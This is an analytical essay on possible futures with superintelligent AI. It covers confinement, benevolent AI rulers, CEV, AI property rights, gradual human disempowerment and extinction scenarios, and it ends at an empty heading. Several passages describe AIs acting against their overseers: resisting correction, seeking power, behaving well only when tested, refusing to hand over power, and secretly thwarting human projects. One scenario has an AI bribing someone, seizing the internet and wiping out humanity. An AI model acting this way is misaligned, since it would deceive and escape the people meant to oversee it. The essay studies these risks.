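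The enslaved god also raises a moral objection unrelated to human safety. If confinement makes the AI suffer, its owners wrong it, however many diseases they cure with its inventions. The objection applies only if things can go badly for the AI itself, which takes more than having goals. A chess program aims at checkmate, but hardly anyone thinks that closing it mid-game harms it. The objection is awkward for people who favour confinement. They usually argue for confining a superintelligence because it would want things its owners don't want it to have, and if it can suffer, those frustrated wants are the most likely source of its suffering.

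The best reply to the worry that confinement would frustrate an AI's wishes is to build an AI that has none. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that one can imagine machines with "no self, no goal for themselves". His group contrasts its plan with older work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. It wants to train the predictor so that preferences are very unlikely to develop. Even if this works, the system might still have experiences, and no accepted test could rule that out. Bostrom also raised the possibility of what he called "mind crime", in which an AI that models people in enough detail might create conscious minds inside its own calculations. An oracle that forecast an election by simulating the voters could then cause suffering even if the oracle itself felt nothing.

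## An AI that governs well: benevolent rulers, hidden protectors and gatekeepers

In three of Tegmark's scenarios, a superintelligence holds power and people depend on its good values, instead of confining it out of distrust. The scenarios differ mainly in how much the AI decides.

The benevolent dictator decides the most and runs society openly, so people at least know where the rules come from. The protector god may be just as powerful, but Conn explains that it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It could make the discovery of a cure look like a lucky laboratory accident, but stopping every flood would reveal its existence, so some preventable suffering has to continue. The gatekeeper decides only that nobody may build another superintelligence. Its world has plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, but technological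 progress is permanently stalled.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed a temporary gatekeeper in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His "AI nanny" would be only mildly superhuman, by which he meant about as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a huge number of robots, and have instructions to:

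- leave its own goals alone, and not increase its intelligence quickly;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals;
- hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

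The AI nanny would abolish disease and scarcity as well as act as a gatekeeper, so it is partly a benevolent dictator with a fixed term. Goertzel argued for building one because nobody can halt technology, small groups can do more and more damage with it, and people are less and less able to monitor those groups. He also thought that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good future, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He disliked the idea of a nanny, but compared it to government, which he also found offensive and necessary. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny*, also considers a nanny that prevents superintelligence forever, which would conflict with his objection to a permanent ban.

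The general argument for an AI that governs well has four premises:

1. People can give an AI good values.
2. The AI keeps them.
3. It has the power to act on them.
4. People are better off as a result.

An AI with the power to govern but without the right values would be a disaster, so a mistake about its values would do far more harm than a mistake about an oracle's.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

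In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want, and he named the result coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He argued that any list of principles meant to give an AI good values would be too short, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the AI would ignore whatever the list left out. His example was Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but disregard their liberty.

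He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. CEV extends this step to much harder questions. It is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

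The wish to be a better person matters when people deceive themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified at the decision once his hatred had faded, the killing is not part of his volition.

The AI would extrapolate from everyone alive at the start, giving the programmers no more weight than anyone else. Yudkowsky defended this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a moral mistake. They ask what advice would stop an atheist American from ruining the future of Islam. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, and by the same reasoning they should follow that advice themselves.

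People would still disagree after all this, and Yudkowsky proposed weighing their preferences by strength and clarity instead of simply counting votes. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where the AI could not predict what people would want, it would leave the options open. If its predictions were too chaotic overall, it would ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

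He also thought that a veto should need less agreement than a command. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions, because they could make the first design too hard to replace. CEV was only meant to be a start. The AI would find out what arrangement humanity wanted, then replace itself with it or switch itself off.

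The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical pattern will develop. Their wishes come largely from the lives they lead, so teaching the hunter-gatherer everything the scientist knows might replace his wishes instead of revealing them. It may also matter who teaches him, since a priest and a philosopher would disagree about what makes a person wiser. Yudkowsky's answer was to begin with changes that are easier to define, such as knowing more facts, and then let the improved person decide what wisdom is. This helps, but the order in which the person learns facts could still affect the result. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers.

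He was more worried that most people might not be kind even after extrapolation. If 80% of humanity didn't care about fairness, they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or take the vote away from the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because the programmers would then be ruling the world, and because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

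A Last Judge would have far more influence than anyone else, which the procedure was designed to prevent. The judge might also reject a good future because it seemed strange. Yudkowsky pointed out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. CEV remains the best-known answer to whose values an AI ruler should have, but the paper describes a goal and doesn't explain how to build a machine that pursues it. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

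### How good the values would have to be

Values that are good in most respects may not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If there are five factors and a future scores 70% on each, its value is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or 17% of the maximum. If the factors were averaged, it would be 70%. In a product, one very low score ruins everything, as in a universe of happy, free and identical clones.

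Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the point with random scores, where each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as a more realistic ceiling than 1, the future with 70% on every factor is worth about 35% of it, still less than the half they require for a "mostly-great" future.

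The factors they have in mind include questions that philosophers have not settled, such as what makes a life go well, and an AI ruler would have to take a side. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation full of friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have run "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. But a universe of happiness machines lacks nearly everything of value if autonomy and growth matter too. The questions of how many people there should be and what rights digital minds should have are just as hard.

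The most natural reply is that a future can be wonderful without being close to the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, wars have ended and nature has recovered. By their definition, if this world is 17% as good as the best feasible future, it is no better than a gamble with a 17% chance of that future and an 83% chance of extinction, yet hardly anyone would choose the gamble over the utopia.

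Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that preferring such a gamble seems bizarre, but they think the theories that avoid it have worse problems. Those theories put a low ceiling on how much value humanity can add, and subtract the bad from the good before applying it. A million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equal happiness and one pleasant solar system could then count as a mostly-great future. But under a theory without any ceiling, it might be right to give up the common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, which they concede can seem fanatical. Their argument gives good grounds for doubting that an ideal future is easy to reach, but weaker grounds for thinking that a happy, free world would be a failure.

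Another reply is that the five scores may not be independent, especially if one AI determines them all. Suppose a single random number, representing the quality of the AI's judgement, sets all five. The average value rises from about 0.03 to 0.17, even though no score has improved on average. But the chance of losing more than 99.9% of the value also rises, from about 18% to 25%, because an AI with poor judgement scores badly on all five.

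Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask how likely a mostly-great future is if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. A benevolent AI would make that effort, so their argument sets a high standard for the AI's values but is no reason to prefer a future that nobody steers.

### Hinton's mothers, and whether an AI would keep its values

Rulers often get worse once they are in power, but Goertzel thought this was a fact about human psychology, not intelligence in general. An AI that wants people to flourish has a reason to keep wanting it, because people would do worse if it stopped. But the same reasoning applies to any goal, so an AI with slightly wrong values would resist correction just as firmly. Goertzel wanted the nanny to be open-minded about its mistakes, but admitted that it might misread that instruction too, and that he had no perfect solution.

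Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the most prominent defender of a caring superintelligence today. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AIs would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate it (Fortune, 2025). According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, he called this the only good outcome and said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

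Hinton's main evidence is that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He told Zhao (2025) that he had held the view for only a few months, and that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts. In October 2026, he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code might still keep the instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he compared such an AI to a mother who would like to sleep while her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

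This is Goertzel's argument with a more familiar example. It explains why a caring AI might stay caring, but not how to make one. In 2025 Hinton claimed only that most such AIs would keep the instinct. In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he adds that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones, which makes his maternal AIs gatekeepers as well. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he expects more powerful AI to come anyway and described the maternal proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

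IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) objected that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first. Finding one is harder because an AI that notices it is being tested may change its behaviour to pass. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. People would then struggle to tell an AI that cares from one that only behaves well under observation.

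The comparison with mothers has other weaknesses. Evolution favoured maternal care because children carry their mothers' genes, and nothing similar links an AI to people. A baby also has very limited control over its mother. Its crying brings her to the cot, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. The AI Hinton proposes is therefore closer to a benevolent dictator than his description suggests.

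### The power a gatekeeper needs

A gatekeeper designed to interfere as little as possible may still have to interfere a great deal. To stop every attempt to build a rival, it has to detect them all, which means watching laboratories and large computers everywhere. If someone finds methods that need less computing power, it may have to watch small computers too. Goertzel accepted that his AI nanny would need global surveillance, and that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now or somebody would have to install it without asking the rest of the world.

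The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to AIs competing with equals, and that the nanny would have no equals. His reply is doubtful, because extra resources help with most goals even without competitors. For example, having more laboratories makes it easier to prevent disease.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at Yudkowsky's institute, disputed the claim that a nanny AI would be easier to build than a fully friendly AI. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, they objected that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel thought it must be easier to keep goals stable in a machine that doesn't radically rewrite itself. He was probably right, but that doesn't make it easier to choose the goals.

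In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin agrees that a superintelligent nanny would be hard to control and proposes a global surveillance state run with narrow AI instead. This would avoid handing the world to a superintelligence, but it would give human rulers the same surveillance powers.

The handover would be difficult too. For up to 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, the nanny would have to allow research on its successor but stop anyone from finishing it too early. Then it would have to judge whether the successor was good enough and, if so, give up its power. If it decided that no candidate was ready, nobody could make it step down, and its role as gatekeeper would become permanent.

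### Living well under a ruler nobody can replace

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that all of this has gone well and asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines do every useful task better than people. This would affect much more than paid work. People would have little practical reason to exercise if a pill had the same effect, or to teach children if a machine taught them better.

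Bostrom thought that life could still be good. People could have intense pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there would be no help. Other purposes would come from traditions and from other people. For example, a friend may want a gift that you made yourself. These are good answers to the worry that people would have nothing to do, but they don't settle who should be in charge, because people could have all of this under a ruler they never chose.

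The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave is still unfree even if a kind master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. By that standard, nobody is free under a benevolent dictator. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li made a related objection to Hinton's proposal. In the CNN report reprinted by Fanatical Futurist (2025), she called it the wrong way to frame the issue and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She added that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity.

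Voters can together replace a government, but no one could replace a superintelligence against its will. This weakens the defense that people already obey governments they can't overrule as individuals. A better defense is that being ruled well may be the best option available. Yudkowsky counted it as an advantage of CEV that humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god, even a humane one, but he thought such a god better than extinction. That ranking is sensible, but it supports an AI ruler only for someone who thinks the real alternative is extinction.

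The protector god does worse than the dictator here. It lets people feel in control when they aren't, and they can't object to a ruler they don't know they have. Anyone who cares about making real decisions loses almost everything without ever finding out, though someone who cares only about how life feels loses nothing.

### When nearly everyone wants to take the risk

In one hypothetical case, 95% of humanity wants to switch on a new superintelligence that promises to let everyone live for thousands of years, but the AI in charge estimates a 10% chance that the new one would kill everybody.

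A gatekeeper would forbid the project even if the risk were one in a million, because its only task is to prevent a second superintelligence. A protector god would make the machine fail without anyone knowing why, and engineers might spend decades looking for the fault in their own work. The AI nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its work but avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, and Goertzel didn't say which takes priority when these instructions conflict.

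Under CEV, the answer depends on why people want the machine. If most of them think it is safe, they are like Fred asking for the wrong box, and the AI should stop them. If they understand the risk and would still accept it after long reflection, the AI wouldn't be correcting a mistake by stopping them. But the other 5% are about 400 million people, who would face a one-in-ten chance of death for something they had rejected. Their strong objection might outweigh a milder wish by the majority. An AI that forbids the machine for this reason is protecting some people from others, as ordinary laws do.

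That defence fails if the danger falls only on volunteers. Suppose the same 95% want an operation that greatly extends life but kills one patient in ten. An AI that forbids it overrules adults about their own lives. Yudkowsky thought that when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He did not extend this to a machine with a genie's powers, and saw little moral difference between committing murder and granting a deadly wish after explaining why it is deadly. An AI that followed this view could forbid many risks that people are now allowed to take, such as climbing dangerous mountains.

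The AI could instead delay the operation for ten years, publish its reasons and then let people choose. Some would probably change their minds. But the figure of one death in ten is the AI's own estimate, and if the AI is far more intelligent than people are, they may have no independent way to check it.

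## People and AIs sharing a rich economy

In Tegmark's libertarian and egalitarian utopias, and in the future that Aaronson and Barak call Futurama, people go on living under familiar laws, markets and governments, and AI makes them much richer. Nobody rules the world, which avoids the problem of a ruler who can't be replaced. But in both of Tegmark's utopias, machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, so people need another source of income and enough influence to keep it.

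Tegmark imagines a libertarian utopia with separate zones for machines, for people and for both, where people can live on income from property. Machines make goods so cheaply that land becomes very valuable by comparison, and a family could live well by selling or renting out a small plot. People who own nothing would have to compete for work with AIs and with uploaded human minds that never sleep.

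The egalitarian utopia relies on a guaranteed income. Shortform's *How AI Could Make a Post-Scarcity Society Possible* explains that in this scenario, robots constantly produce surplus wealth, so the government can pay everyone enough to buy whatever they need. People may still look for work, but they will find little. This world lasts only as long as nobody builds a superintelligence.

Both utopias depend on the claim that people whose labour nobody needs can live on capital or transfers as long as the law is upheld. This could fail if AIs have no reason to obey the law, or if people lose their say in what the law is.

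### Futures in which people still work

Futurama doesn't depend on the claim, at least at first, because people still have jobs. AI does many expert tasks at a small fraction of today's cost, but most people feel no more inferior to it than to a car that outruns them, and hardly anyone thinks it is sentient. Aaronson and Barak expect some accidents, mostly caused by human carelessness or malice. They suggest that engineers limit in advance how much damage a system could do even if it behaved like an adversary, and that new systems might go through trials before wide release, as medicines do.

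In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that the real future will look roughly like this. They mean the title to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

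Their prediction rests on how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate four stages: the invention of a method, such as large language models; the products companies build with it, such as an AI code editor; early adoption; and the slow adaptation of people and organisations. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. A model can therefore do well in tests long before anyone has a useful product, and longer still before an industry reorganises around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI, because businesses have little use for systems they can't rely on.

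Gwern's point that human decisions are slow and expensive applies to these checkers too, so companies have a reason to do without them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that errors are also expensive and that the law can require supervision, which is a good answer for hospitals but a weaker one for advertising.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035, but she thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She is right that we can infer little about where a change will end from its speed. A slow transition would give governments time to adapt, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, but it would only postpone the question of what people will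 live on if machines eventually replace them.

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. That November, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of points they agreed on. These included that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, roughly an AI that can do everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree, mainly about how soon that could happen.

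Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten. It might defeat most diseases and help poor countries catch up with rich ones. He thought people would keep working for a while because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. But this principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. If $1 of computing does what a person does in a day, no employer will pay much more than $1 for that day. Amodei accepted that the present economic system might eventually stop making sense, and suggested that a universal basic income could be part of the answer.

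Since then he has sounded less confident about the transition. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers on the way to the good future, he warned that democracy rests on a bargain that might fail once the economy no longer needs ordinary people.

### Why AIs might respect property

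The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe among AIs that care nothing for them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares preparing for far more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and needn't share the locals' values, but wants low prices and neighbours who don't steal. He argues that if AIs keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

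Hanson adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could support many descendants, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests that older generations pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal, a proof that AIs and all their successors would have benign values.

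*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why the strong might obey such a law. Law works as a promise by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members attack others. A gang that wants to rob a minority must first persuade most of the powerful to break the promise, and everyone it approaches has a reason to report it. Even a successful robbery sets a precedent, so each robber could be the next victim. Both reasons could hold among AIs, since neither depends on kindness. The law could therefore protect people who have very little power themselves, provided that enough powerful AIs keep one another in check.

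In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property so that they, like people, would have something to lose if property rights collapsed. He uses Alaska as an example. Its wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards and the economy would collapse. Giving AIs wages and property would also give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, since a company could recover its training costs only from an AI that wanted to repay them.

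Assadi names three cases in which the argument fails:

- One AI becomes more powerful than everyone else together. It would need no one's cooperation, so the precedent wouldn't worry it. Assadi gives an explosive improvement in AI software only a 5–10% chance, because computing power would stay fixed while the software improved and the AI would have to generate all its own data.
- AIs coordinate so well that they can do without property rights. He doubts this because AIs could still hide information from one another and break promises, and neural networks are opaque even to themselves.
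- AIs respect one another's property but not people's. He thinks this is likelier if people deny AIs any rights, since that would give AIs a common cause.

The last of these is the most worrying. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that a clear line between two groups makes it easier for one to rob the other, because everyone can guess who will join which side, and the robbers can treat the robbery as a special case that threatens no one else. The essay therefore recommends many kinds of AIs, mixed in with people, and warns against separate legal systems for people and AIs.

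Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection with examples in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They argue that human law gives animals no rights except those that suit people, that nobody respected the dodo's property, and that conquerors often ignored the property of other peoples. Assadi replies that people can't bargain with ants because they can't talk to them, while AIs can talk to people. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although Amazon is far better organised.

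But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a state that is stronger than either. Assadi's discussion of the Cherokees fits the situation better. The United States had made treaties with them and could talk to them, but took their land anyway. He argues that this was a mistake because it made other tribes distrust American promises and worsened the wars that followed. That may be true, but the settlers' property stayed secure. An AI that studied the case could conclude that a society can rob one clearly marked group while its other members go on trusting the courts.

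In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal models to argue that people and AIs are currently in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by striking first, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more than victory. Assadi points out that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. His own argument is meant to work even after AIs stop wanting it, but it then depends entirely on their fear of a bad precedent.

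### Growing richer while owning less

Even if AIs never steal anything, people could end up owning almost nothing compared with them. Suppose people own half of all capital, worth $50 trillion, and AIs and the companies they run own the other half. People's capital grows 5% a year and the rest grows 30%. After 20 years, people have

50 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ $133 trillion,

and the others have

50 × 1.30²⁰ ≈ $9,503 trillion.

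People are 2.65 times richer than they were, but their share of all capital has fallen from 50% to about 1.4%.

The outcome depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If people could buy shares in the AI economy, earn the same 30% and spend only two percentage points of it each year, their capital would grow at 28% and they would still own about 42% after 20 years. So people who want to keep their share need access to the best investments and must save nearly as much as AIs do, which would be hard if AIs spend nothing on food, housing or children.

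A small share might not matter if everything people want becomes cheaper. The danger lies in things that AIs also want and nobody can make more of, such as land. If land became ten times as expensive over those 20 years, people's wealth would buy only about a quarter as much of it. Tenants would be at risk, though landowners would be safe, as they are in Tegmark's version.

A tax could easily make up for this. In the twentieth year, a 1% tax on the other side's capital would raise about $95 trillion, nearly twice what people owned at the start. The hard part would be getting the owners of more than 98% of everything to keep paying it.

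*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* grants that living off capital may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but disputes that it would leave people in charge. History gives that doubt some support. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, note that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They mean this as reassurance that the first owners of AI or of outer space won't rule forever, but it also suggests that people could lose the head start they would have over AIs.

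### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument that people could lose their influence without any theft or revolt. The loss would be gradual, unlike a sudden takeover, and 80,000 Hours' article of the same name stresses that it could happen even if no AI ever sought power or deceived anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too.

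In the economy, the process begins when companies replace workers with cheaper AI. Companies that keep their workers lose customers to those that don't. Wages then make up less of total income, so people account for less of total spending, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Owners also hand over investment decisions because AI makes better ones, so they no longer direct the assets they own. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people get richer but matter less, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AIs outbid them for resources. The capital example above is a relative loss as long as land stays cheap, but becomes an absolute one for tenants if land becomes expensive.

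So far, only people have made ideas and passed them on. When an idea badly harms the people who hold it, that harm has usually slowed its spread. AI could produce most stories, news and arguments, and serve as a friend or partner to many people. Ideas could then change much faster, and those that keep people hooked, or that suit AIs, could spread even if they are bad for people.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. A government that treats them too badly faces strikes, tax evasion and mutiny. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the work of soldiers and officials, citizens have much less to withhold. Laws may also become too complicated for people to understand without AI.

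Each system can make the others worse. Rich AI companies can lobby for favourable laws and pay for media that make those laws popular, and a government that depends on their taxes has little reason to slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to affect what happens to them, or even to stay alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people's loss of influence is permanent only if they also lose every realistic way of getting it back.

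*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI revenue to states funded by oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where people can be fairly comfortable and still have little political power. Norway's citizens do have political power, but the country was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions matter most when they are in place before the money arrives.

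*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. The paper treats social media recommendation algorithms as evidence that memetic capture has begun, and claims they have shifted elections. That is more than the evidence supports. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election, and found almost no effect on the users' political attitudes.

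*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways they wouldn't endorse. Merely following advice didn't count. Severe cases came up in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, although users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others. That preference matters more than the low rate for the argument that societies could lose influence, because it gives companies a reason to build chatbots that encourage such conversations. But the study can't show whether whole societies are losing influence.

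### What votes can do without workers

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because millions of people without work could riot, elect governments that ban automation, or stop buying the products that fund the research. But a backlash would protect people only if it came while they still had power, and a slow decline may never produce an event that triggers one.

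Goldstein and Salib base a broader defence on the history of industrialisation. Marx saw real dangers in it, such as low wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that capitalism would collapse. Markets and democracy adapted in ways nobody could have planned, including the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib expect them to adapt again if people update the institutions, perhaps radically.

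One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments is that leaders who need many votes have a reason to spend on public goods. A dictator with $1 billion can give a thousand key supporters $1 million each, but an elected leader who needs 50 million votes could give each voter only $20 with the same money, so roads, schools and research are a cheaper way to win. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change as long as leaders need a large number of voters.

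Another argument treats democracy as a promise. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer to share their wealth, but the poor know the rich may withdraw the offer once the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the offer believable, because the vote is hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib admit that the argument weakens if AI makes revolt impossible. They reply that new weapons may make ordinary citizens more dangerous, and that poor AIs may demand redistribution themselves. The first reply is not very reassuring, and the second explains why rulers might share with AIs but not with people. The comparison with Marx's time has the same weakness, since nineteenth-century workers won concessions partly because factories and armies needed them.

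People would still start with a great advantage, because they already have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies run by AIs with their own legal identity, relies on this when it considers whether such companies would speed up disempowerment. Voters could tax the companies and spend the money on people who lose their jobs. People may work less when the state takes more of their pay, so this tax might do less damage than a tax on people, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure.

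*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the vote could lose its force anyway. Elections continue, and representatives approve what AI systems recommend, but no person can follow the reasoning well enough to dispute the recommendations. This is a possible future rather than an evidence-based forecast. Goldstein and Salib note that voters could respond without understanding the details, by noticing that things are going badly and voting the government out. That works only if the next government can govern without the same advice.

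*Token Taxes* argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. The same reasoning supports deciding early who may vote. Goldstein and Salib recognise that easily copied AI voters could break democracy. In a country with 100 million human voters, an AI that made 200 million copies of itself would hold two-thirds of the votes.

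## Human extinction caused by AI

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines human extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would not meet this definition, because about 800,000 would survive. If the survivors could never rebuild enough for a viable future, that would be irreversible civilisational collapse. Permanent disempowerment would leave people numerous and even rich but unable ever to win back their influence, for example after copied AIs had outvoted them.

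An argument for extinction therefore has to explain more than an argument for catastrophe. People live on every continent, differ in how much they depend on electricity and trade, and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction needs to explain why attempts to stop the disaster would fail and why no group anywhere would survive it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the chance that an AI catastrophe leads to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment as

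*p* × (1 − *Q*),

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once it has happened. If *p* is 20% and *Q* is 95%, the result is 1%. So two people can agree that AI will probably cause a terrible disaster and still disagree completely about whether it threatens humanity's future.

### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman tell one story for each possible answer to the question of who, if anyone, means to kill:

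- No one: Robots win legal rights, take over nearly all jobs and outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and people starve.
- States: Rival countries give fleets of drones fixed rules for answering border violations. A small violation sets off larger and larger counterattacks, which leaders can't call off without looking weak.
- Institutions: Robotics companies with their own defences end up at war with governments. One of them releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain with it, but the bargaining fails.
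- Individuals: People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in realistic simulations before they carry it out.
- AIs: A social media company's AI bribes and frightens someone into handing over a more capable AI. Together they take over the internet and win a war with the help of people who side with them. They keep the survivors comfortable until robots can run the economy alone, then use all living things as raw material.

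The killers in these scenarios don't always intend to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman apply the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who aims at one victim and kills another is still a murderer. If two states start a war that spreads to the whole world, they therefore count it as intentional killing by states.

These stories are about "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. The drone war kills almost everyone and the company's disease kills most people, but neither story explains what happens to the rest. The starvation story could end in extinction if the machines' pollution made the planet uninhabitable. Only the story about AIs leaves behind something with both a reason to use up the survivors and the means to do it. It best explains how the last 800,000 people might die, though it also needs the most advanced technology.

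### The takeover argument and its numbers

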